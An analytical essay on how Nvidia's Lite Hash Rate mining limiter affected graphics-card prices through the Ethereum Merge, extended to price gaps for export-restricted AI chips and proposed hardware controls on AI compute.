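NiceHash's statement doesn't match the prices. If miners had not been discouraged at all, they would have paid as much for an LHR card as for a full-rate one. In August they paid $300 to $400 more for full-rate cards, and in November Tom's Hardware still put the difference at 10 to 20%. The statement is closer to the truth for early 2022, when the premium was so small that the limiter hardly affected what anyone paid, though low mining income was probably a bigger reason for this than the software.

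Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took the opposite view at a UBS investor conference on 6 December 2021 (date from GuruFocus' *NVIDIA Corp at UBS Global TMT Conference (Virtual) Transcript*, 2021). According to ForkLog, she said miners would not be able to unlock LHR cards completely, and large miners would turn to specialised cards instead of gaming ones. She also said Nvidia didn't know what share of its gaming cards went to miners.

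Five months later, NiceHash disproved the prediction about unlocking. The claim about specialised cards was already doubtful when Kress made it, because sales of CMPs, Nvidia's own cards for miners, had fallen 60% in the latest quarter. They fell again in the next one.

Meanwhile, Ethereum's network gained about 120 TH/s in the two months to late October. At the rough 2021 market price of $18 per MH/s, the latest quarter's CMP sales of $105 million would have bought less than 6 TH/s. Even if Nvidia received only half the market price, the whole quarter's sales would have supplied about a tenth of the increase. CMPs clearly didn't supply most of the new speed. Some of it came from Chinese miners restarting old machines abroad.

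Kress may still have been right that the limiter sent miners elsewhere. Retailers told TechSpot in September that miners were paying more attention to AMD's RX 6600 XT, and one suggested in October that they were buying the cheapest RX 6600s. Between August and September, prices of AMD's current cards rose 7% on average, while Nvidia's did not rise. TechSpot concluded that the limiter had lowered the prices of Nvidia cards that would otherwise have been good for mining. In August, at least, a gamer could buy an LHR 3080 for $1,450 instead of a full-rate one for $1,800, but gamers who wanted an AMD card bore part of the cost.

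### What was left for the full unlock

By the time NiceHash released the full unlock, buying cards for mining made little sense. In April, TechSpot (2022) reported that a 3080 Ti earned less than $3 a day and would take more than 400 days to pay for itself, even at list price. Cibean thought the unlock might matter less than it seemed because Ethereum was expected to abandon mining soon (*Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*).

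Ordinary shops had stock again too. Tom's Hardware found a new 3080 for $1,000 around the end of March, below that month's eBay average of $1,283.

The indirect comparison suggests that a small premium remained. In April, the 3090 cost $479 more than the 3080 Ti on eBay, $179 above the $300 difference in list prices. It cost $156 more than it would have at the same percentage markup over list price as the 3080 Ti. In May, the gap between the two cards fell to $304.

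Price changes for other cards suggest a cause other than the unlock, despite its timing. These are the changes in Tom's Hardware's average prices from April to May.

| Card | Ethereum mining | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Never limited | −19% |
| RX 5700 XT | Never limited | −18% |
| RTX 3080 10 GB | Both versions | −19% |
| RTX 3070 | Both versions | −18% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | Both versions | −12% |
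| RTX 3080 Ti | Fully unlocked on 7 May | −12% |
| RTX 3060 | Fully unlocked on 7 May | −12% |
| RTX 3070 Ti | Fully unlocked on 7 May | −9% |
| RTX 3050 | 90% unlocked on 19 May | −12% |
| RTX 3080 12 GB | 90% unlocked on 19 May | −6% |
| GTX 1650 | Of little use to miners | −10% |

The gap closed because cards that had always mined at full speed lost value faster than Lite Hash Rate cards. The newly unlocked 3080 Ti, 3070 Ti and 3060 fell in price about as much as the GTX 1650, and at least as much as the two cards that NiceHash unlocked later and only partly. If miners had rushed to buy the unlocked cards, their prices should have held up better. The comparison with the two later cards is weak because eBay recorded only 208 sales of them in May.

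The unlock could also have lowered the prices of full-rate cards and the RX 5700 XT by giving miners more alternatives. But Tom's Hardware attributed the fall in prices to lower cryptocurrency values and wrote that demand from miners had "effectively evaporated". The 3090 also faced competition from the new 3090 Ti, which dropped from $2,300 to $1,829 in the same month.

The restored speed added modestly to a miner's income. Tom's Hardware estimated that a fully unlocked 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day in early May, or 3.2 cents per MH/s, so the extra 32 MH/s brought in about $1 a day. If that income had held steady until Ethereum mining ended in September, it would have totaled about $135, less than the $157 drop in the card's average price between April and May.

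## June to December 2022: the end of Ethereum mining

A faster mining card is worth more only while there is something to mine. Once buyers expect mining to stop on a certain day, the premium has a ceiling, and the ceiling drops every day:

largest premium = lost hash rate × daily income per MH/s × days of mining left

The actual premium is smaller when gamers outbid miners for the LHR card, or when it earns too little to cover its electricity and the owner switches it off.

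### The ceiling for an RTX 3080

NiceHash released its full unlock on 7 May 2022, 131 days before Ethereum mining ended. Miners took in $969.4 million that month, according to The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 27% in May* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022) gives the network's hash rate on 13 May as 1,126.7 TH/s, so each MH/s earned about 2.8 cents a day. A 3080 at half speed lost 49 MH/s, or $1.36 a day. At that rate, it would have earned $178 less than a full-rate card by the Merge.

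Ethereum miners earned $528 million in June, according to The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 45% in June* (2022). *Ethereum Hashrate Slides As Falling Price, Rising Energy Costs Trouble Miners* (2022) puts the hash rate late that month at about 900 TH/s. The percentage fall in The Block's *Ethereum mining, staking revenues down more than 50% in September* (2022) implies August revenue of about $842 million, but that total includes rewards for people who had already deposited ether for proof of stake, so it overstates what miners earned. Kiffer and colleagues give a hash rate of 874 TH/s on 7 September.

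| Date | Days of mining left | Income per MH/s per day | Ceiling, LHR card at 50% speed | Ceiling, LHR card at 70% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2022 | 131 | 2.8 cents | $178 | $105 |
| 1 July | 76 | 2.0 cents | $73 | $43 |
| 1 September | 14 | at most 3.1 cents | at most $21 | at most $13 |

In summer 2021, by comparison, a market made up only of miners would have produced a premium of about $831.

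The ceiling fell 59% between 7 May and 1 July because the number of days of mining left fell 42% and the crash in ether cut income per MH/s by 30%. Mining income then recovered somewhat, but by September there were too few days left for that to matter.

These small amounts apply only to LHR cards whose owners did not use the full unlock. *Ethereum Difficulty Bomb* (2022), a newsletter from the mining pool 2Miners, reported that LHR and full-speed cards had the same hash rate from May. The ceiling was therefore already about zero for anyone willing to run the unlocking software.

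### Guessing the date

After so many postponements, nobody buying a card in May knew that mining had 131 days left. The day after the unlock, philipma1957 (2022) wrote in an EVGA forum thread, *NBminer has unlocked LHR 100%*, that expanding a mining operation was risky. Two other users, Cancel077 and jaredbyoung, expected the Merge in five to six months and two to three months respectively, though jaredbyoung allowed a few more months if things went badly.

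At May's income, a full-rate 3080 would have been worth at most $82 to $122 more than a half-speed one with two to three months of mining left, and $204 to $245 more with five to six months left. The two users could therefore have disagreed by $100 or more about that maximum, even if they agreed about ether's price.

Some buyers considered how much time was left for mining. According to jaredbyoung, miners had stopped buying up cards because a card took about nine months to pay for itself. A commenter in legcramp's HardForum exchange suggested that a payback period of a year and a half was too long with proof of stake coming.

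Prices from early 2022 suggest that buyers then expected mining to last longer. An item in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* put a new LHR 3080 at roughly $1,500 and used full-rate ones at $1,900 and up. The comparison is direct but rough, and the $400 gap is larger than the 10 to 20% that Tom's Hardware had estimated the previous November. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Drops 22% in Value Over the Past Week* (2022) gives mining income on 10 January as 4.68 cents per MH/s. At that rate, an LHR 3080 running at 70% of full speed would have earned about $340 less than a full-rate card by the Merge. Anyone who paid $400 extra was probably counting on mining after September or on a higher ether price. Sellers may also have been asking for more than they got.

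Possible delays mattered most near the end of mining. On 1 September, the last two weeks of mining were worth at most $21 more on a full-rate 3080 than on a half-speed one. If a buyer saw a 10% chance of a six-month delay, that chance alone was worth up to $27.

### Prices from June to November

No dated pair of LHR and full-rate prices for the same model has been found for these months, so the comparisons are indirect. The table continues the series of eBay average prices from Tom's Hardware. The August and early September figures come from the site's article *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. The estimate for 15–30 September comes from subtracting the figures for the first two weeks of September from Tom's Hardware's figures for the whole month.

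| Period in 2022 | 3090 minus 3080 Ti | 3090 price above 3080 Ti | 3070 minus 3070 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | 25% | −$100 |
| June | $142 | 15% | −$102 |
| July | $156 | 17% | −$105 |
| August | $121 | 14% | −$84 |
| 1–14 September | $131 | 17% | −$81 |
| 15–30 September | about $60 | 8% | about −$83 |
| October | $57 | 8% | −$83 |
| November | $60 | 7% | −$89 |

The price gap between the 3090 and the 3080 Ti was $304 in May, almost exactly the $300 difference in their list prices. In June it fell to $142. If the cards' other differences were still worth $300, full mining speed would have been worth minus $158, which is absurd, so the list-price difference was no longer a useful baseline.

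One reason may be that buyers distrusted used 3090s, which were more likely to have spent a year or more mining. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, a used 3090 on eBay cost 12% less than a new one in a shop, while a used 3080 Ti cost 5% less. The discount was also larger for the 3090 than for the 3080 Ti in September and October. But Nvidia had effectively stopped making the 3090, which may have kept the price of the remaining new ones high.

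The price gap between the 3070 and the 3070 Ti barely changed when mining ended. It stayed between $81 and $105 during these months, close to the $100 difference in list prices. This makes the lowest estimate of the July 2021 premium, $17, less plausible, because it was based on the assumption that gamers would pay only $50 more for a 3070 Ti.

Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) charts eBay prices per MH/s of mining speed for several cards, smoothed over ten days. Grothaus, the software engineer who writes the blog, had collected similar data in 2021, when TechPowerUp reported that the average had fallen from $26 per MH/s on 16 May to $20 about a month later.

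The 2022 series is a chart without printed values, but the same calculation can be done with the eBay averages. In the first half of September 2022, a 3080 cost $6.20 per MH/s, a 3060 Ti $6.40 and a 3090 $7.40. From 1 September until the Merge, each MH/s could earn at most 44 cents. Mining Ethereum could repay only about 7% of the price of a 3080, so buyers must have wanted the card for something else.

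Grothaus also noticed a small rise in prices just before the Merge. He suggested that there were too few sales for a reliable average, or that news coverage had attracted bargain hunters. Prices should have fallen as the time left for mining shrank, but by then that time accounted for so little of the price that other influences could easily hide its effect.

### Why prices fell

Ether's crash, sales of used mining cards, better supply and the next generation of cards all pushed prices down in 2022. They affected different cards at different times, which makes it possible to partly separate their effects. The table shows changes in average eBay prices, including those in the June update from Tom's Hardware.

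| Card | Ethereum mining | May to June | June to August | August to 1–14 September | 1–14 to 15–30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 5700 XT | Never limited | −30% | −12% | −21% | −11% |
| RTX 3090 | Never limited | −24% | −13% | −6% | −10% |
| RTX 3080 10 GB | Both versions | −19% | −9% | −8% | −5% |
| RTX 3070 | Both versions | −19% | −11% | −7% | −7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | Both versions | −20% | −8% | −8% | −13% |
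| RTX 3080 Ti | Unlocked in May | −16% | −13% | −8% | −2% |
| RTX 3060 | Unlocked in May | −11% | −11% | −2% | −9% |
| GTX 1650 | Of little use to miners | −11% | −11% | −8% | +3% |

#### Ether's crash

June's fall was mostly due to lower mining income. By 17 June, ether had lost 72% of its value since the start of the year and stood at $1,068 (Gordon, 2022, *The crash in crypto prices may be good news*). According to Tom's Hardware, by mid-June a 3080 earned about 85 cents a day after electricity, and a new miner would have needed about a year and a half to recover the card's price.

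Prices of the best mining cards fell 19 to 30% in June, while the price of the GTX 1650 fell 11%. The number of cards sold on eBay fell 4%. If a larger supply of used cards had been the main cause of the price drop, sales should have risen, so weaker demand probably mattered more that month. In a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral, the analyst Jon Peddie said that speculators had withdrawn along with the miners.

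From June to August, mining card prices no longer stood out, falling by 8 to 13%, about as much as the price of the GTX 1650, although mining income was recovering. Whatever was lowering prices that summer affected gaming cards just as much.

#### Used mining cards

Miners had started selling their cards before the Merge. In June, Tom's Hardware found sets of six 3080s on eBay for as little as $2,500, or about $417 each, when the average 3080 cost $728. Prices of the six current models launched in late 2020 fell 20% on average that month, more than those of newer models. Those six were also the most likely to have been used for mining for a long time.

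Combined sales counts for the 3060 Ti, 3070, 3080 and 3090 roughly doubled after 15 September. They averaged about 160 a day in June and July, 130 a day in the first half of September and 268 a day in the second half. In October they averaged 261 a day, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales of the GTX 1650 stayed at about eight a day from early September through October.

More sales at lower prices usually mean more sellers. Some buyers had probably been waiting for the Merge too, but if they had caused most of the extra sales, prices should have risen. The timing also suggests that many miners kept their cards running until the last day.

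#### Better supply

Shops had plenty of new cards. In June, TechSpot thought retailers might struggle to sell their RTX 30 cards before the next generation arrived. Yet shop prices fell only 3% that month, compared with 14% on eBay, so the supply of new cards was probably not the main cause of June's drop. It better explains the rest of the summer, when prices for miners' cards and gamers' cards fell together. By October, many Nvidia models and all of AMD's cost less than list price in shops, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Retail Prices Continue to Decline in October* (2022).

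#### The RTX 40 series

Buyers also expected better cards soon. Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Bloomberg in June that people did not want to buy graphics cards that could be obsolete in two quarters. Nvidia presented the RTX 40 series on 20 September, five days after the Merge, and Tom's Hardware thought that much of September's price drop followed the presentation.

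The new cards turned out to be expensive, and this effect partly reversed. In November, average eBay prices for the 3090 and 3080 Ti rose more than 7%, according to Tom's Hardware. Prices also fell less than a mining-industry forecast had suggested. Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, expected card prices to fall 25% by the end of the year, or 15% at best. From August to November, the 3070 fell 16%, the 3080 11% and the 3090 9%.

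### The Merge as a test

Ethereum mining income fell to zero within a day at the Merge on 15 September, but people expected the event, so it could have affected card prices long before then. This limits its use as a natural experiment. If everyone had been certain of the date, the value of mining would have fallen gradually to zero, and card prices would not have changed suddenly that day. A sudden drop could come only from people who had hoped for a delay, or from miners selling cards they no longer needed.

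Lost mining income can explain little of the fall in the 3090's price lead over the 3080 Ti, which shrank by about $71 from the first half of September to the second. The 3090 mined about 44 MH/s faster than a partly unlocked 3080 Ti, but that extra speed could earn at most $19 in the last two weeks of mining. A 10% chance of a six-month delay would have added no more than $25. The 3090 was only about 12 MH/s faster than a fully unlocked 3080 Ti, so the lost income in that comparison was even smaller.

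At least $27 of the change must therefore have another cause. Obvious candidates are used 3090s, since eBay sales of the model rose from 23 to 50 a day, and the RTX 40 presentation. Both occurred in the same half-month, so these averages cannot separate their effects. Daily prices for 15 to 19 September would help to do so, although some buyers were already waiting for the new cards before the presentation.

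Ethereum mining ended on 15 September, so it could not have supported a premium after that date. The 3090 still cost $57 to $60 more than the 3080 Ti that autumn, which must have reflected its extra memory, its slightly faster gaming and the condition of the cards on sale.

### Mining other coins

Miners could still switch to smaller cryptocurrencies. Kiffer and colleagues measured how much of Ethereum's computing power moved to them, converting each coin's hash rate into its Ethereum equivalent. At the peak, at least 41% had moved. More than five months later, at least 12% was still on the smaller cryptocurrencies. Harper had expected about 16% in the long run.

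The largest share of the mining power leaving Ethereum went to Ethereum Classic, a separate coin that split from Ethereum in 2016. Its hash rate rose from 50 TH/s on 7 September to 308 TH/s on the day of the Merge. The new miners did not increase the number of coins the network paid out, so a card that had already been mining there earned about a sixth as many as before.

Income from mining the smaller coins settled at about one-eighth of what mining Ethereum had earned for the same amount of computing. The upper estimate for Ethereum was 3.1 cents per MH/s a day, so the smaller coins earned at most 0.4 cents. At that rate, a full-rate 3080 would have earned about 38 cents a day, less than the 62 cents its electricity cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tom's Hardware reported right after the Merge that most cards were making less than 50 cents a day.

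Some people mined anyway. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts by miners who hoped the coins would rise in value, used the cards to heat their homes or believed in proof of work. With free electricity, a full-rate 3080 still earned up to 19 cents a day more than an LHR 3080 running at half speed, unless the LHR card's owner used unlocking software.

### Nvidia drops the limiter

Four weeks after the Merge, Nvidia removed the limiter. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that driver 522.25 let LHR cards mine at full speed. Nvidia had not mentioned the change in the release notes. A Reddit user, Timbers007, discovered it when a 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s.

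PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed with its own test that the new driver removed the limit. A 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic ran at 75 MH/s on an older driver and just over 103 MH/s on the new one. This is good evidence because the site tested both drivers with the same mining program and the same model of card.

Nvidia's reason is unclear. TechPowerUp called the change a last-ditch effort to clear unsold RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer found that unlikely, since few miners were left to buy them. It estimated that a 300-watt card would have needed about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even, almost six times the speed of the unlocked 3080 Ti. Nvidia may simply have had no reason to keep maintaining the code.

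The RTX 40 cards seem to have launched without a limiter. Digital Trends notes that the driver that removed the limiter also added support for the RTX 4090, the first card in the new series. PC Gamer had seen no mention of a limiter on the 4090. Neither point is confirmation from Nvidia, but a new limiter would have had little purpose after Ethereum mining ended.

### Did any premium survive?

If buyers disliked the restriction itself, rather than the lost mining income, they should have kept paying more for full-rate cards after the Merge on 15 September. The best period to test this is the month that followed, when LHR cards still had the limiter but it cost almost nobody any money. From mid-October, owners could remove the limiter by updating their driver.

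Paired prices for the full-speed and LHR versions of the same card are not available for those four weeks. The closest direct evidence is an anecdotal report from about March 2022, in which legcramp saw no price gap on the 3080 even though mining was still profitable and the limiter still reduced an LHR card's mining speed by about 30%. If buyers strongly disliked the restriction, a gap should have appeared then too.

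Opinions on forums were divided. One poster on TechPowerUp's forum hated artificial limits in hardware or software and was glad that someone had defeated this one, but did not say how much avoiding it was worth. On EVGA's forum, a user called fugly16, who had to return a full-rate 3080 under warranty, was unhappy that the replacement would probably be an LHR card. Two days after the unlock, fugly16 wrote that there was no need to worry any more, so for this owner, at least, the problem was the lost speed.

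The indirect comparisons also show no sign that full-speed cards still carried a premium. If the limiter had been holding down the price of the 3080 Ti, that price should have moved closer to the 3090's after a new driver removed the limiter in October. The gap was about $60 in late September and $60 in November. The test is weak, because many buyers may not have heard about the change, which Nvidia never announced, and the RTX 40 launch was moving both prices.

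Wear on the older full-rate cards could also have offset a small premium for having no limiter. If buyers would have paid $20 more to avoid the limiter but wanted $20 off for the risk of a worn-out card, the two versions would have sold for the same price.

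## 2023 to 2026: price gaps between restricted and unrestricted AI chips

Researchers in AI governance have proposed building controls into AI chips so that a regulator could slow the chips down or check how owners use them. It is unclear whether any of this work draws on the prices of LHR cards. The proposals deal mainly with whether such controls can be built and how owners might defeat them.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes the mechanism most similar to Nvidia's limiter, a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows down only when needed. LHR cards similarly ran games at full speed but slowed down Ethereum mining. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a signed digital licence that the chip would check, and warns that more research is needed on how owners could get around throttling on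 current chips.

Petrie (2024) argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that existing chips could support such licences within a year if they verify their firmware, refuse older versions and have secure memory. He expects physical attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The LHR cards suggest that cheaper attacks are also a risk. Later LHR cards refused old drivers, but NiceHash still unlocked them with software that any miner could download.

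Hardware news sites have briefly compared AI chips with LHR cards. WhatPSU's *To comply with US export controls NVIDIA prepares the GeForce RTX 4090* compared LHR cards to the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China. In September 2026, *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器*, from the Chinese gaming site 3DM, reported that AI companies were buying ordinary RTX 5090 gaming cards in bulk. It described the LHR limiter as Nvidia's response to the last such rush and noted that users had fully bypassed it after about a year.

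Buyers cannot yet choose between an AI chip with a governance control and the same chip without one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), hardware enforcement remains largely theoretical. Similar controls are common elsewhere. The American think tank CNAS (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps. However, Apple sells no unrestricted iPhone with which to compare prices. The closest available comparison uses chips that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules.

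### Slower versions for China

The export rules limit the processing performance of chips that companies may sell to China. Nvidia designed the 4090 D and the H20, a data-centre chip, to stay under the limit. Comparisons with faster chips are indirect, because the models differ in more than one way.

One way to compare these gaps with the mining case is to divide the slower version's discount by the share of performance it lost. A result of 1 means the price fell in proportion to speed. In August 2021, LHR 3080s cost 17 to 22% less than full-rate ones and mined 30% slower with the software of the time, for a ratio of 0.6 to 0.7.

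| Slower version | Faster version | Market and date | Discount | Performance lost | Discount ÷ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHR 3080 | Full-rate 3080 | eBay, August 2021 | 17–22% | 30% | 0.6–0.7 |
| RTX 4090 D, list price | RTX 4090, list price | China, December 2023 | 0% | 6% | 0 |
| RTX 4090 D, list price | RTX 4090, asking price | China, late 2023 | 41% | 6% | 6.8 |
| Eight-chip H20 server | Eight-chip H800 server | China, early 2024 and a year earlier | 30% | about 85% | 0.4 |
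| Eight-chip H20 module | H200 module, Nvidia's expected price | China, December 2025 | 20% | 83% | 0.2 |
| Eight-chip H20 module | H200 module, grey market | China, December 2025 | 31% | 83% | 0.4 |

#### The RTX 4090 and 4090 D

The 4090 D launched at 12,999 yuan, the same list price as the original 4090, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*. *China’s exclusive RTX 4090D graphics card has been tested* (Rocky, 2024) reports tests in which the 4090 D was about 6% slower in both games and AI, so its list price included no discount for the lower speed.

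But few people in China could still buy a 4090 at list price. By late 2023 many sellers were asking more than 22,000 yuan for one, because the export rules had cut off supply. Buyers were paying the extra 9,000 yuan to get a top-end card before the 4090 D went on sale, so that premium doesn't measure the value of the 4090's 6% speed advantage. Measuring it would require street prices for both cards from the same week.

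#### The H20 and its faster relatives

The data-centre chips lost far more speed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* relays a Reuters report that distributors were offering servers with eight H20s for 1.4 million yuan. Servers with eight H800s, an earlier export version, cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier. The H20's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, is about 85% lower than the H800's.

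*Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (Reuters, 2025) gives prices from December 2025, when the Trump administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China. Reuters' sources expected a module of eight H200s to cost about 1.5 million yuan. A module of the slower H20 had sold for about 1.2 million yuan before Beijing blocked it, and grey-market H200 modules cost over 1.75 million.

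Reuters puts the H200 at roughly six times the H20's performance. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts it at 13 times, but only its H200 figure appears to include a shortcut for data containing many zeros, which doubles the theoretical speed. Without the shortcut, the ratio is 6.7, close to Reuters' number.

A buyer of the H20 therefore paid nearly five times as much per unit of computing speed as a buyer of the H200 would have paid at its expected price. This may be partly because the H20 kept most of the H200's memory speed, moving 4.0 terabytes a second against 4.8, a loss of only 17%. When the discount is compared with the loss in memory speed instead of computing speed, the discount-to-loss figures rise from 0.2 and 0.4 to 1.2 and 1.9. The discount was small relative to the loss for buyers who needed computing speed, but larger than the loss for those who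 mainly needed memory speed.

Gamers kept LHR prices up because the mining limiter did not affect gaming. Buyers who cared mostly about memory speed could have supported the H20's price in the same way.

This evidence is weak, however. Nvidia sets its own prices for these chips, whereas resale prices of graphics cards were free to move. Reuters reported only an expected price for the H200, at a time when the H20 was no longer available. Six months later, Nvidia had still sold no H200s to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). Because Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, buyers also bore the risk that Beijing would refuse the imports, as The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* explains. If the price allowed for that risk, it understated the value of the extra speed.

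### A mining card put to work on AI

A 2025 study of Nvidia's mining cards also shows the importance of memory speed. Xing tested the CMP 170HX, which cost about $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. It uses the same chip design as the A100, a data-centre chip that the United States bars from sale to China. Hundreds of thousands of mining cards were no longer needed, and Xing wanted to know whether they could relieve China's shortage of AI hardware.

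Nvidia left the card's memory almost as fast as the A100's, because mining needs fast memory, but slowed much of its arithmetic. In 32-bit calculations the card reached 0.39 trillion operations a second, about 1/32 of its theoretical speed. The restriction slowed one instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. When Xing compiled the test programs to multiply and add separately, the card reached about 6.2 trillion operations a second, half its theoretical speed. 64-bit calculations stayed extremely slow even with this change.

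Xing then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A language model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which depends mostly on memory speed. The estimates for an unrestricted card scale down the A100's results to account for the card's fewer cores or slightly slower memory.

| Task | Speed as a share of the unrestricted estimate |
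|---|---|
| Reading the prompt, with the workaround | 14–45% |
| Writing the answer, as sold | 39–78% |
| Writing the answer, compressed versions of the model, with the workaround | 50–78% |

In half of the configurations, the card also generated at least as much text per watt as the A100 was estimated to. But its 8 GB of memory is too small for large models, and PyTorch, the software that many AI developers use, could not use the card's fast 16-bit arithmetic.

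Nvidia intended the card to be useful only for mining. The study shows that it was still partly useful after mining ended, and that removing features with one purpose in mind does not determine how useful the hardware is for another. However, the study measures speed and offers no evidence that buyers bid up the price of used mining cards for AI.

### Banned chips at American and Chinese prices

For Nvidia's newest chips, the price gap is the difference in what the same hardware sells for in two countries. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, and the United States does not allow its sale to China. A server with eight B300s runs equally fast in both countries, so the price gap does not reflect a difference in speed.

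| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($570,000) | about $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $550,000 (April figure) | over 2 |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | not given | 5–6 |

The first two rows come from Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The Chinese price for June comes from Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times. The Financial Times put the American price at nearly $400,000, which would raise June's multiple to almost 3. The November figure, from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, is the top of a range of asking prices and may be well above what most buyers paid.

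In late 2025 the ban added only about 14% to the price, because smugglers could still get the chips into China fairly easily, even though exporting them was just as illegal then as a year later. Prices rose sharply in 2026, after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. The price gap therefore reflects enforcement more than the value of the chip.

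Several other things affect these prices:

- **Smuggling costs:** Servers with the H100, an older banned chip, once sold in China for up to 50% above the official price. After shipping, tariffs and other charges, resellers kept only 10 to 20%, according to TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted*.
- **Missing support:** Nvidia refuses to service or repair restricted products in China, which should lower what buyers will pay. Independent repair shops fill some of the gap, as GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes.
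- **Legal risk:** Many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions, Reuters reports. That also lowers demand.
- **Scarcity:** A worldwide memory shortage has raised prices even where no ban applies.

Gaming cards give some idea of how much a shortage can raise prices. In October 2026, Shenzhen dealers were asking 55,000 to 60,000 yuan for an RTX 5090, up from an initial price of 15,000 to 16,000, according to IT之家's *显卡一日一价* (2026). The United States restricts exports of the 5090 to China, but the slower RTX 5080, which Nvidia sells there, had also risen from about 8,000 to 17,000 yuan. If the shortage alone doubled the 5080's price, it could also account for a large part of the 5090's increase. IT之家 gives no price for the 5090 D, the reduced version for China, which would be the direct comparison.

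The price of older banned hardware rose along with that of the B300. Between late 2025 and June 2026, servers with the A100, launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Their speed had not changed, so lost performance did not cause the increase.

### How far the mining comparison goes

Anyone could look up the day's earnings per MH/s and work out how much the limiter cost. Rent is a rough equivalent for AI chips. According to Reuters, rents in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract in April 2026. If that figure is for a B300 server, a server bought for 7 million yuan would take about three years to pay for itself before electricity, compared with eight to twelve months for a 3080 in summer 2021. But rents depend on the contract and the customer, and a company that uses its own chips may value them quite differently.

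The limiter also slowed only one use, mining. Export versions of AI chips lose speed in many kinds of work, and by different amounts, so there is no agreed measure of lost speed to divide the price gap by. LHR and full-rate cards were also both legal to buy and sell, so the premium, about a fifth of a full-rate 3080's price in August 2021, did not have to cover the risk of prosecution.

A location check or usage report doesn't reduce the work a chip can do, so even a perfect measurement of lost speed would not predict what buyers would pay to avoid one. The model used for mining would put the premium at zero. Any premium would have to come from concerns that mining prices barely reflected, such as secrecy, distrust of the manufacturer or fear of how the control might be used later.

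#### The risk of later restrictions

The main counterargument is that a control that does no harm now could cost the buyer money later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a regulator could withhold a chip's licence if the chip turned up in the wrong country, and a cautious buyer might take that risk into account. Suppose someone pays $550,000 for a server and sees a 10% chance that a regulator will disable it when half its value is left. The expected loss is $27,500, or 5% of the price, even though the server has lost no speed. The probability is invented, but the calculation shows why the premium for an unrestricted chip need not be zero.

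Recent events give buyers reason to think this way. On 19 November 2026 an American rule took effect that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries. The rule did not change the chips' speed, but it made one of their most profitable uses illegal. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers soon offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that would have rented computing power to Chinese customers, and that rental prices dipped.

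That episode also weakens the argument a little, because the rule reduced the value of those chips even though they had no built-in control. Owners of untracked chips also face the risk of new laws, but a tracker makes enforcement more likely.

Distrust could matter most in China, where the Cyberspace Administration has called some American graphics products a security risk and asked about possible backdoors, according to GamersNexus. A chip with a foreign tracker might sell there at a large discount, if the government allowed its import.

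#### Smugglers in the role of miners

The mining model may still apply to smugglers. Miners paid extra for full-rate cards because they could use them for something gamers did not need, and smugglers would have a similar reason to pay extra for untracked chips. At April 2026 prices, moving a B300 server from the United States to China added about $450,000 to its value. That amount, minus the cost and risk of smuggling, is the most a smuggler should pay to avoid a tracker that works. Law-abiding buyers might also pay a little more for untracked chips if they expected smugglers to bid for them second-hand, just as some gamers may have bought full-rate cards with resale to miners in mind.

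A control could also make a chip more valuable. Petrie suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that accurate location reports would help owners prove that they had not diverted their chips. A tracked chip may be the only kind that a data centre in a country under suspicion can buy legally, in which case untracked chips could sell for less than tracked ones.

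### Nvidia's position and the bills in Congress

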